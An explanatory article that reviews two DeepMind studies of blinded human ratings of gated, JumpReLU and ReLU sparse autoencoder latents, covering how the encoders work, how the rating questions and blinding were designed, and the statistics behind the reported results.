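# Blinded Human Ratings of Gated, JumpReLU and ReLU Sparse Autoencoders

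## The sparse autoencoders that were compared

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites the activity at one chosen place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a programming language. In 2024 Google DeepMind published two studies in which human raters judged how interpretable individual dictionary entries were, without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared a new "gated" type with the standard ReLU type on the language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared another type, JumpReLU, with gated and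 TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, but did not include ReLU autoencoders in the comparison. Both papers concluded that the types they compared were similarly interpretable. The types differ partly in their encoders and partly in their training, and how widely the conclusion applies depends on those differences.

### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can record activations at several sites in a layer, and the DeepMind papers use three. The attention output comes from the part of the layer that moves information between tokens, and both papers take it just before that part's final linear map. The MLP output comes from the part that processes each token separately. The residual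 stream is the running total to which both parts add their results.

Reading an activation one number at a time, as if each neuron had its own meaning, mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes one suspected cause, superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so concepts interfere slightly with one another, but the arrangement works as long as only a few concepts are present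 at a time.

If that picture is right, the natural unit of analysis is the direction, and the task is to find the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Here x₀ is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f(x) is a non-negative number giving the strength of that direction on this token. A latent is one direction together with its strengths across tokens. (The DeepMind papers call it a "feature", a word others also use for concepts in the model itself.) There are far more latents than numbers in the activation, and nearly all of them are zero on any one token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer model, and Anthropic's summary page of the same name reports that a layer with 512 neurons became more than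 4,000 latents.

### The ReLU autoencoder and its loss

The standard design, which the gated paper takes over from Bricken and colleagues and calls the baseline, has two parts. The encoder turns the activation into strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned vectors. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent is active on a token exactly when its pre-activation, the number that enters the ReLU, is above zero.

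Training adjusts the matrices and vectors to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ, and it keeps most latents at zero. The directions have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the network could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

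Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, and the sum of the latents' strengths is a substitute for that number. A count changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. After training, researchers can still use the count to measure sparsity. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder.

Sparsity is worth little if the sum no longer resembles the activation, so the second measure is reconstruction fidelity. In the gated paper Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the model's activation with the reconstruction, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Their score, loss recovered, places the result between two reference points:

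loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Gemma-7B's original prediction loss was 2.54, and replacing its layer 20 residual stream activation with zeros raised the loss to 19.59. Using a gated autoencoder's reconstruction instead, with an L0 of 12.3, gave a loss of 3.03, which recovers 97.14% of the increase. A ReLU autoencoder recovered almost the same share, 97.15%, with an L0 of 27.8. This pair illustrates the paper's claim that gated autoencoders use about half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders for comparable fidelity.

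Percentages like these look better than they are, because replacing the residual stream with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any other replacement does better. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that its largest autoencoder scored 98.2% on the same scale, but putting its reconstructions into GPT-4 gave a loss that corresponded to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The JumpReLU paper mainly measures the increase in prediction loss, without comparing it to the loss from zeros. Its secondary measure is the reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation.

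### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has the side effect of making latent activations too small. Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent, λ is 1, and the activation's true strength along the latent's direction is 1. If the encoder outputs f, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. Perfect reconstruction, at f = 1, gives a loss of 1, but the loss is lowest at f = 1/2, where it is 3/4. The trained encoder therefore outputs half the true strength without any gain in sparsity, since the latent is still active.

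This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and it also appears in full-sized autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure it with a ratio that is 1 for unbiased reconstructions and lower when the reconstructions are too small. At the same site in Gemma-7B, the ratio was 0.80 for a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 13.8 and 0.997 for a gated one with an L0 of 12.3.

Shrinkage alone would matter little to a human rater, because a latent whose strengths are all a fifth too low is still active on the same tokens, in the same order. But in an experiment on a one-layer model, correcting shrinkage recovered only a small part of the gated design's advantage in fidelity. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues removed the shrinkage by freezing the directions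 of trained ReLU autoencoders and learning only a new scale and shift for each latent. They infer from the remaining gap that the gated autoencoders had learned better directions. If so, the two types give raters different latents, and it was an open question whether the gated ones would be easier or harder to understand.

### The gated encoder

A ReLU encoder does two jobs with one number. The number's sign determines whether a latent is active, and its size determines how strongly. Only the first job calls for a sparsity penalty. The gated encoder therefore computes two numbers for each latent and multiplies the results:

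f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] · ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second factor gives the latent's strength. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set each latent's row of W_mag to its row of W_gate times a learned positive number. For each latent, both paths then project the activation onto the same direction and differ only in scale and offset.

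Gradient descent can't train the gate directly, because its output is either 0 or 1 and so provides no slope. The gated loss has three terms. The first is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's pre-activation, which puts no pressure on the strength path to shrink. The third is another reconstruction error, computed with the gate's positive pre-activations as the strengths, which trains the gate to open for latents that help the reconstruction. This third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate's shrunken values do not distort the dictionary.

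Running the decoder twice increases the compute needed for each training step by up to 50%. To make the training compute equal, the researchers gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents, in most cases 196,608 compared with 131,072. Raters in the first study therefore saw latents from autoencoders that differed in size as well as type.

### JumpReLU and TopK

The JumpReLU encoder returns to a single number per latent and gives each latent a threshold θ of its own, which is above zero. For a pre-activation z its output is

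JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

where H is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 if it is negative. Below the threshold the output is zero, and above it z passes through unchanged.

A toy model in an appendix to the gated paper illustrates the benefit. Suppose a concept is present on half of all tokens. When it is absent, interference from other directions scatters z around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, z is scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plain ReLU would activate on half of the tokens without the concept. A cut-off at 1 would reduce that to about 16% and still catch about 98% of the tokens with the concept. A ReLU autoencoder can have that cut-off only by subtracting 1 from every pre-activation, so when z = 1.5 it outputs 0.5 instead of 1.5. Doubling the output helps on average, but in this case gives 1.0, which is still too low. JumpReLU with θ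 = 1 outputs the correct value, 1.5.

| Pre-activation z | Plain ReLU | ReLU after subtracting 1 | The same, doubled | JumpReLU, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer the toy model as an aid to intuition and did not test it empirically. It suggests a reason why thresholds might also matter to a human reader, since weak activations of a latent tend to be noisy and a threshold removes the weakest.

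JumpReLU autoencoders also have a simpler loss, which penalises the count of active latents directly:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

This count has no useful slope with respect to θ on a single token, but its average over many tokens does. A slight increase in θ switches the latent off on tokens where z was just above the old threshold, which reduces fidelity somewhat and lowers the penalty by λ for each such token. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the average slope with a straight-through estimator, which uses the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. The penalty does not depend on how strong an active latent is, so it no longer causes shrinkage.

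TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought to large language models, keep the k largest pre-activations on each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

### One encoder, two ways of training it

The gated and JumpReLU encoders look different on paper, but with tied weights they are the same function. Take one latent and ignore the offset b_dec. The gate opens when w_gate·x + b_gate is above zero. Tying means that w_mag equals ρ·w_gate for some positive ρ, so multiplying the condition by ρ turns it into w_mag·x + ρ·b_gate > 0. Now write z for the pre-activation of the strength path, w_mag·x + b_mag. The condition becomes

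z > b_mag − ρ·b_gate

The threshold θ = b_mag − ρ·b_gate does not depend on the token. When θ is positive, the output is z if z is above θ and zero otherwise, which is the definition of JumpReLU.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence in the JumpReLU paper and add that the two types "are trained using a different loss function". Their comparison of gated with JumpReLU autoencoders is therefore a comparison of training methods. The gated type is trained with an L1 penalty on the gate and an auxiliary reconstruction, and the JumpReLU type with a direct penalty on L0. These methods produce different dictionaries. JumpReLU autoencoders gave more faithful reconstructions at equal L0 and had more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens, though these were a tiny share of all latents. The researchers also trained gated autoencoders in two ways, with the original loss and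 with a variant that weights each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. The types compared in the first study differ more, because a ReLU autoencoder has no separate threshold. Similar ratings for gated and JumpReLU latents are therefore weak evidence about whether adding a threshold to a ReLU encoder makes latents easier or harder to understand.

### Why fidelity was not enough

In the papers that introduced them, the new types gave more faithful reconstructions at equal L0. In the conference version of the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that this need not make an autoencoder more useful for understanding the model. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents, one for every possible activation, of which exactly one is active on each token. Its L0 is 1 and its reconstructions are perfect, but it is a lookup table whose entries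 reveal no structure in the activations. Real autoencoders are nowhere near this limit, but a better score could still come from latents that people can't interpret. Researchers had no agreed test of how useful a set of latents is, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a plausible proxy, whether people can understand the latents, and had raters judge a random sample of them.

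## What the raters were asked and what they could not see

In both studies, the rating question defined "interpretable". Raters in the gated study looked at one latent at a time and decided whether some explanation accounted for its behaviour, especially on the examples where it was most active. They wrote down any explanation they found, then chose Yes if the latent was interpretable, No if it was not, or Maybe.

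Rajamanoharan and colleagues state that the instructions in the conference paper are the ones the raters received. The instructions contain no rule for how much doubt turns a Yes into a Maybe, and the account of the study mentions no test of the written explanations on new text. A Yes therefore means that the rater believed the explanation fitted, and each rater had to decide how close a fit was enough. In an appendix, the researchers report weak evidence that the raters judged differently, and they take this as a sign that such labelling is still partly subjective.

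The JumpReLU study kept the gated study's three answers but changed the question. Raters saw summary information about a latent and examples from its full range of activation strengths, then decided whether it was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it mostly responds to a single concept. They added a short explanation if they had one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that the setup closely follows the gated study, so the raters may have applied much the same standard in practice. If they took the two questions literally, though, they could label the same latent differently.

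### One latent, two labels

A hypothetical latent is active on 10,000 tokens in a large sample of text. It is strongly active on 500 of these, all of them quantities in recipes, such as "two" in "two cups of flour". It is weakly active on the other 9,500, of which only 30% are quantities in recipes. The rest are dates, prices and stray punctuation.

A rater's label depends on both the question and how the examples were sampled. A rater with the gated study's question can write "quantities in recipes", see that this fits every strong example, and choose Yes. A rater who must decide whether the latent is mostly monosemantic must also weigh the weak activations. The explanation fits 3,350 of the 10,000 tokens, about a third, which supports answering No. But the rater never sees all 10,000. If the display contains equal numbers of strong and weak examples, the explanation fits 65% of them, and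 Maybe or even Yes becomes reasonable.

Which activations raters consider matters for comparing architectures, because a threshold removes only a latent's weakest activations. If that makes latents easier to understand, the improvement should appear mainly at the low end of the range. In the first version of the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues remark that ReLU autoencoders tend to have many weakly active latents and that their effect on interpretability is unclear. Yet the gated study, the only one of the two that included ReLU autoencoders, directed raters mainly to the strongest activations. The question in the JumpReLU study gave the low end more weight, but all three types of autoencoder in that study cut off low pre-activations in some way. Neither study therefore compared latents with and without such a cut-off using a question about the whole range.

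Gated and ReLU autoencoders differ in their thresholds, and they also seem to learn different directions. That second difference could well show up at high activations, where the gated study's question was most sensitive.

### The 2023 study behind the design

Judging a latent by its strongest examples was already a known risk. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe their rating study as similar to an earlier one at Anthropic, in which Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues had noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who reads only their top examples. They therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from each, and scored the intervals separately against a single interpretation of the whole latent or neuron.

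A single annotator, who was one of the authors, did the scoring without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, using a rubric with five parts:

| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the interpretation fits the highlighted, highly active tokens | 0–5 |
| How well it fits the output tokens that the latent or neuron makes more likely | 0–3 |
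| Whether any output tokens that do not fit are clearly separated from the rest by the size of the effect | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth part applies only when some output tokens do not fit. The median interval of a latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it.

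The intervals also confirmed that weak activations are harder to explain. For example, when a latent for Arabic script was barely active, 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script by the researchers' automatic measure, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. The imagined recipe latent is an exaggerated version of this one.

One annotator was enough to detect a gap as wide as 12 against 0, but two types of autoencoder are likely to differ by much less, and then one person's habits could account for the result. The DeepMind studies used several raters but dropped most of the rubric. Raters gave each latent one overall label, with no separate score for specificity or for effects on the output. A latent active on most verbs could get the same Yes as one active only on quantities in recipes, if the rater accepted "verbs" as an explanation. The three-label scale also can't distinguish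 an architecture whose latents are clear from one whose latents are exceptionally clear, because both get Yes.

### The dashboard

In the gated study, raters used dashboards from SAE Visualizer, an open-source library by Callum McDougall that imitates the displays Anthropic built for its own research. The left-hand pane summarised the latent with a histogram, which in displays of this kind shows how often each activation strength occurs, and lists of the tokens that the latent most promotes and demotes as the model's next word. The rest of the dashboard showed text samples on which the latent was active to various degrees. Raters could hover over any token to see its exact activation.

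The full dashboard ranged from the strongest examples down to text on which the latent was inactive. Raters in the gated study could therefore see the weak activations too, but the wording of the question drew their attention to the strong ones. How closely each rater looked at the rest is unknown.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reproduce part of one dashboard, for a latent from a gated autoencoder trained on the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma-7B. The latent seems to promote words such as "above" and "aforementioned" where the text is about to refer back to something. Both the passages in which the latent is active and the words it makes more likely support this explanation. Another latent could be active on a recognisable kind of text but promote an unrelated set of words, and the instructions do not specify which label to give it.

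### The raters

The raters in the gated study were all co-authors or colleagues with earlier experience of interpreting sparse autoencoder latents. In a checklist attached to the conference version, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe them as permanent members of the research group that ran the study. Five people rated latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated latents from Gemma-7B. János Kramár designed and analysed the study, and Tom Lieberum implemented it. Lieberum also ran the rating study in the JumpReLU paper, whose method section mentions five human raters but does not describe them.

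Experience helps raters spot patterns quickly. A newcomer might not notice that a latent responds to the second half of a split word, or to the closing bracket in one programming language, and so answer No. But because the raters were specialists, the labels measure only whether specialists with a good dashboard can explain a latent. People outside the field might find far fewer latents interpretable. This need not affect a comparison between architectures, as long as specialists have the same advantage with each type.

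The raters' possible bias is a more serious concern. Researchers who introduce a new autoencoder have a reason to hope that its latents will do well, and their close colleagues may share that hope. With a question as open as "is there an explanation?", a rater could unintentionally favour the new design by looking a little longer for an explanation. To guard against this, the studies hid where each latent came from.

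### Single-blind and double-blind

In a single-blind drug trial, the patients do not know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. In a double-blind trial, the staff who treat the patients and assess the results do not know either, so they cannot pass on hints or interpret an ambiguous result in the drug's favour. (Medical researchers use both terms somewhat loosely, and careful reports say exactly who was kept uninformed.)

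The terms don't fit a rating study well because a latent has no expectations, so nobody corresponds to the patient. The people whose knowledge could affect the outcome are the raters, whoever prepares and hands out the dashboards, and whoever analyses the labels.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their experiment "a small double-blind study" in the introduction to the first version of the gated paper, and they kept the phrase in the conference version. Raters saw the latents in random order and were not told which autoencoder, site or layer each one came from. This procedure blinds the raters, but neither version describes keeping anyone else uninformed. Perhaps a program shuffled the latents and served the dashboards so that nobody could give the raters hints, though the authors do not explain the phrase. The method sections of both versions, like the JumpReLU paper, use the word "blinded",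 which matches the documented procedure better.

Raters may become stricter or more lenient as they work through dozens of latents, and a random order helps keep this drift from falling mainly on one architecture. Hiding which autoencoder produced each latent guards against partiality towards the new design. Hiding the site and layer guards against other preconceptions, such as the belief that latents from early layers are simple and those from late layers obscure.

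### The attention latents in Gemma-7B

The blinding failed in one respect. Because of what Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a debugging issue, the raters judged the latents from Gemma-7B's attention outputs separately from the others, and so knew which site these came from. The three sites were sampled equally, so this affected 64 of the 192 Gemma-7B latents. The raters could also have inferred that the other 128 came from the MLP output or the residual stream.

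Knowing the site does not tell a rater whether a latent is gated or ReLU, because the separate batch contained both types. A rater who expected attention latents to be hard to understand had no reason to mark down one type more than the other. The main analysis also compares gated with ReLU latents from the same site, so general leniency or severity towards attention latents would largely cancel out. The lapse is more damaging to comparisons between sites in Gemma-7B, where a low score for attention latents could partly reflect the raters' expectations.

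### What the dashboard could have given away

The dashboard did not name the architecture, but raters might have been able to guess it from the histogram. This is an inference from how the encoders work, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not report that any rater noticed or used this clue.

Because of its threshold, a gated latent's histogram should have a gap between zero and the smallest activation, while a ReLU latent's can continue down to zero, often with many small values. The raters had experience with sparse autoencoders, and some had co-written a paper that describes the gap, so they were better able than most people to recognise it.

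The gap would be easier to see if it was large and the bars were narrow. Suppose a gated latent has a threshold of 2 and a maximum activation of 40. In a histogram with bars 1 unit wide, the first two positions would be empty, and an attentive rater might notice. With bars 4 units wide, the gap would be hidden inside the first bar. Raters could also see exact values under the mouse, and one who checked several weak examples without finding a value below 2 might suspect a threshold. Neither clue would be conclusive, because some thresholds may be too close to zero to notice, and a ReLU latent might happen to have few weak activations in the sample shown.

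Shrinkage is less likely to reveal the type of autoencoder to raters. ReLU autoencoders understate activation strengths, but strengths also vary from one latent to another, so a rater who sees an activation of 8 cannot tell that it should have been 10.

A simple way to check whether blinding worked is to ask raters to guess each latent's architecture after labelling it. If there are two equally common types and the raters are right about half the time, the dashboards revealed little about the architecture. The account of the gated study includes no such test. Removing the histogram and the exact values would have eliminated the most obvious clues, but also information that raters might use to judge a latent. The text samples could still have differed, because a threshold removes the weakest examples. That difference is part of what the raters were supposed to judge, so no redesign of the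 dashboard could hide it completely.

In the JumpReLU study the same clue would have been weaker, assuming that its raters saw similar histograms. Gated and JumpReLU encoders compute the same kind of function, so latents of both types should have a gap, and a rater could not use it to tell them apart. A TopK latent has no fixed threshold, because whether it is active on a token depends on how strongly the other latents respond there. Its histogram would therefore be more likely to thin out towards zero than to stop at a particular value. An expert might have picked out some TopK latents this way, but would have found it much harder to tell JumpReLU latents, the new type in that study, from gated ones.

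## The gated and ReLU comparison on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B

In the gated study, gated latents scored slightly higher than comparable ReLU latents, but chance could plausibly account for the difference. With No counted as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, the mean difference was 0.13, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Almost all of the difference came from the MLP output, one of the three sites.

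### The sample

Rajamanoharan and colleagues sampled latents from every combination of site and layer on which they had trained autoencoders. Pythia-2.8B had 15 combinations, from the three sites in each of layers 4, 12, 16, 20 and 28. Five raters each judged one gated and one ReLU latent per combination, for a total of 5 × 15 × 2 = 150 latents. Gemma-7B had 12 combinations, from the three sites in each of layers 6, 13, 20 and 27. Six raters each judged one latent of each type per combination and a seventh judged two of each, for a total of (6 + 2) × 12 × 2 = 192 latents.

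| | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of site and layer | 15 | 12 |
| Raters | 5 | 7 |
| Latents per rater | 30 | 24 (one rater: 48) |
| Latents in total | 150 | 192 |
| Gated–ReLU pairs | 75 | 96 |
| Pairs per site | 25 | 32 |

The comparison used 342 latents from the two models, in 171 pairs, 57 from each site. The two latents in a pair came from the same model, layer and site, and the same person rated both.

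The ReLU dictionaries were 50% larger than the gated ones, to equalise training compute. On Pythia-2.8B's residual stream, where many latents had stopped activating in early runs, the researchers mostly used smaller dictionaries, with 49,152 latents for ReLU and 32,768 for gated. They swap these two sizes in an appendix, probably by mistake, since the main text and the results tables both contradict it. A larger dictionary can divide a broad concept among several narrower latents, which might make each one easier or harder to explain. The ratings can't separate this effect from that of the architecture.

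A bigger gap in the description is that neither version of the paper gives the sparsity (L0) of the autoencoders that supplied latents to the raters. The researchers trained several autoencoders of each type at each site and layer, with different sparsity penalties, so they could have had a wide choice. For the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma-7B, the tables list eleven ReLU autoencoders with L0 between 10.4 and 124.8, and ten gated ones with L0 between 8.2 and 212.1. For the attention output in layer 27, they list only three ReLU autoencoders, two of which have an L0 that rounds to zero.

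The meaning of the comparison depends on which autoencoders the researchers chose. The layer 20 ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 27.8 recovers 97.2% of the loss, while a gated autoencoder with almost the same L0, 28.0, recovers 98.5%. If raters scored latents from these two similarly, that would suggest that the gated autoencoder's higher fidelity did not make its latents harder to understand. Another gated autoencoder matches the ReLU one's fidelity with an L0 of 12.3. If raters scored its latents higher than the ReLU ones, the cause could be sparsity rather than the gate, since a ReLU autoencoder with a stronger sparsity penalty might have improved in the same way.

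### Why the latents were paired

Labels depend on the rater as well as the latent. A strict rater might answer Maybe for a gated latent and No for a ReLU latent, where a lenient rater would answer Yes and Maybe. If No, Maybe and Yes are scored 0, 1 and 2, the gated latent scores 1 more than the ReLU latent with either rater. Taking differences within pairs removes the effect of a rater's general strictness, along with anything that makes all latents from a particular layer or site easy or hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that pairing does this without assuming a particular statistical model of how raters, layers and sites affect the labels.

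Pairing keeps differences between raters and layers from adding to the estimate's uncertainty. It does not change the estimate itself, because every rater judged equal numbers of gated and ReLU latents from every combination. Subtracting the overall ReLU average from the overall gated average would also give 0.13.

A lot of noise remains, however, because the two latents in a pair are separate random draws from dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries. One may be clear and the other obscure for reasons unrelated to the architecture. This differs from a trial in which the same patient tries two drugs. The Gemma-7B rater with a double share also had two gated and two ReLU latents in each combination, and the paper does not explain how the researchers matched them. The matching can't affect the mean difference, but it can slightly affect the rank test.

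### The signed-rank test on ten invented pairs

The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a modification due to Pratt. It checks whether the differences in favour of one type outweigh those in favour of the other by more than chance would readily produce. These ten pairs are invented to show the steps and do not come from the study:

| Invented pair | ReLU label | Gated label | Label difference | Rank |
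|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No (0) | Yes (2) | +2 | 9.5 |
| B | No (0) | Yes (2) | +2 | 9.5 |
| C | Maybe (1) | Yes (2) | +1 | 6.5 |
| D | Maybe (1) | Yes (2) | +1 | 6.5 |
| E | No (0) | Maybe (1) | +1 | 6.5 |
| F | Yes (2) | Maybe (1) | −1 | 6.5 |
| G | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | 0 | dropped |
| H | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | 0 | dropped |
| I | Maybe (1) | Maybe (1) | 0 | dropped |
| J | No (0) | No (0) | 0 | dropped |

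The mean label difference is 6/10 = 0.6. To run the test:

1. Order the pairs by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The four zeros take places 1 to 4, the four differences of one step take places 5 to 8, and the two differences of two steps take places 9 and 10.
2. Give pairs of equal size the average of their places. One-step differences get rank 6.5 and two-step differences get 9.5.
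3. Drop the zeros and add up the ranks on each side. The pairs that favour gated sum to 9.5 + 9.5 + 6.5 + 6.5 + 6.5 = 38.5. The one pair that favours ReLU contributes 6.5.
4. Work out how often chance would favour gated at least this strongly. If the architecture makes no difference, each of the six non-zero differences is as likely to be negative as positive, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. In one pattern all six are positive, and in four patterns a single one-step difference is negative. These five are at least as favourable to gated as the observed pattern, so p = 5/64 = 0.078.

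The test is one-sided because it counts only patterns that favour the gated autoencoders. With 171 pairs there are too many patterns to list, so software normally uses an approximation.

Pratt's modification includes the zeros in the ranking, while Wilcoxon's original method removes them first. Without the zeros, the one-step differences would get rank 2.5 and the two-step differences 5.5, so a change from No to Yes would count 2.2 times as much as a change from No to Maybe. With the zeros included, it counts about 1.5 times as much. Both methods give p = 0.078 in the invented example, but the choice can matter on other data, and with only three possible labels there are bound to be many zeros.

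### The bootstrap interval on the same pairs

The researchers also computed a bootstrap confidence interval to estimate how large the difference is, which the test doesn't do. The interval shows how much the mean difference would vary if they had drawn other latents. They can't repeat the study thousands of times, so a computer draws new samples from the pairs they already have.

With the invented data, the computer draws ten pairs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some pairs can come up more than once and others not at all. One resample might be A, A, C, F, F, G, H, I, J, J, whose differences average 0.3. After thousands of resamples, the computer sorts the averages and cuts off the lowest and highest 5%. The middle 90% runs from 0.1 to 1.1.

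BCa, which stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated", adjusts where the cuts fall. The bias correction moves both cuts up if more than half of the resampled averages lie below the observed average of 0.6, and down if fewer than half do. The acceleration allows for skewed data, in which the uncertainty of the average changes with its size. It is calculated from how much the average shifts when each pair is left out in turn. In the invented data, 50.2% of the resampled averages lie below 0.6 (counting exact matches as half) and there is hardly any skew. The cuts move from the 5th and 95th percentiles to the 5.2nd and 95.2nd, and the interval is still 0.1 to 1.1.

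A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so it usually agrees with a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the invented example, though, the interval excludes zero but the p-value is above 0.05. The two can disagree when the evidence is borderline because the interval is for the average and the test is based on ranks. The evidence is also borderline in the real study.

### The results

The first version of the gated paper has a p-value for each model as well as for the whole sample. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report these results:

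| | Pairs | Mean label difference | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 171 | 0.13 | [0, 0.26] | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | about 0.13 | [−0.07, 0.33] | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | about 0.13 | [−0.04, 0.29] | 0.13 |
| MLP output | 57 | 0.40 | [0.18, 0.63] | 0.003 |
| Attention output | 57 | 0.05 | [−0.16, 0.26] | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | [−0.28, 0.12] | 0.59 |

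(The means for the two models are the midpoints of their intervals, since the paper gives only the intervals.)

The results are similar for the two models. Both sets of results slightly favour gated, but each interval includes zero. Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, showed no sign that the label differences varied between the models (p = 0.95) or that latents from one model were easier to interpret (p = 0.84). Pooling the models therefore seems reasonable. It narrows the interval, but the p-value remains just above the conventional 0.05.

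Each site had 57 pairs and label differences are whole numbers, so the rounded site averages correspond to totals of +23 labels for the MLP output, +3 for the attention output and −4 for the residual stream, or +22 over all 171 pairs. The overall average of 0.13 is what would result if the gated latent were rated one label higher in about one pair in eight and the two latents tied in all the others.

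The real pairs varied far more than that. If the mean difference is normally distributed, an interval of ±0.13 implies a standard error of 0.13/1.645 = 0.079. Multiplying by the square root of 171 gives a standard deviation of about 1 for the individual differences. A typical pair therefore differed by about one label, with some pairs favouring gated and others ReLU, and the average advantage is small compared with this scatter.

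The interval may also be somewhat too narrow. Several raters judged latents from the same site and layer, probably from the same two autoencoders. If one ReLU autoencoder trained badly, all the pairs that included its latents would tend to favour the gated one. A bootstrap that draws pairs one at a time treats them as independent. Resampling whole combinations of site and layer, of which there were only 27, would account for this dependence, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not mention doing so.

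There is also some doubt about whether the test should have been one-sided. In the first version of the paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say the test was meant to find out whether gated autoencoders are more interpretable, which would justify testing in only one direction. In the conference version, they write that they ran it because their estimate was positive. If they chose the direction after seeing the data, they would presumably have tested the opposite claim had the estimate been negative, so the p-value should account for both possibilities. A two-sided test would roughly double it, to 0.12.

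Published descriptions of this result differ. In the first version of the paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that they can't definitively call gated latents more interpretable, but that these latents are "at least comparable". In the conference version, they call the two types "similarly interpretable". In a post announcing the paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues called gated latents "either comparably or more" interpretable. A summary on Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, reported no significant difference. All four descriptions are consistent with an interval from 0 to 0.26, but "similarly" also implies that a difference of 0.26 would be small. The study set no equivalence margin for judging whether it is.

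### A 90% interval with a 95% label

In the text of the conference version, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call [0, 0.26] a 90% confidence interval, but in the caption of the figure that shows the distribution of labels, they call it a 95% interval. The two levels can't both be right, because a 95% interval from the same data has to be wider than a 90% interval.

A normal approximation shows by how much. With a standard error of 0.079, the 95% interval is

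0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.079 = 0.13 ± 0.155

or about [−0.02, 0.28]. Zero is then inside the interval instead of at its edge.

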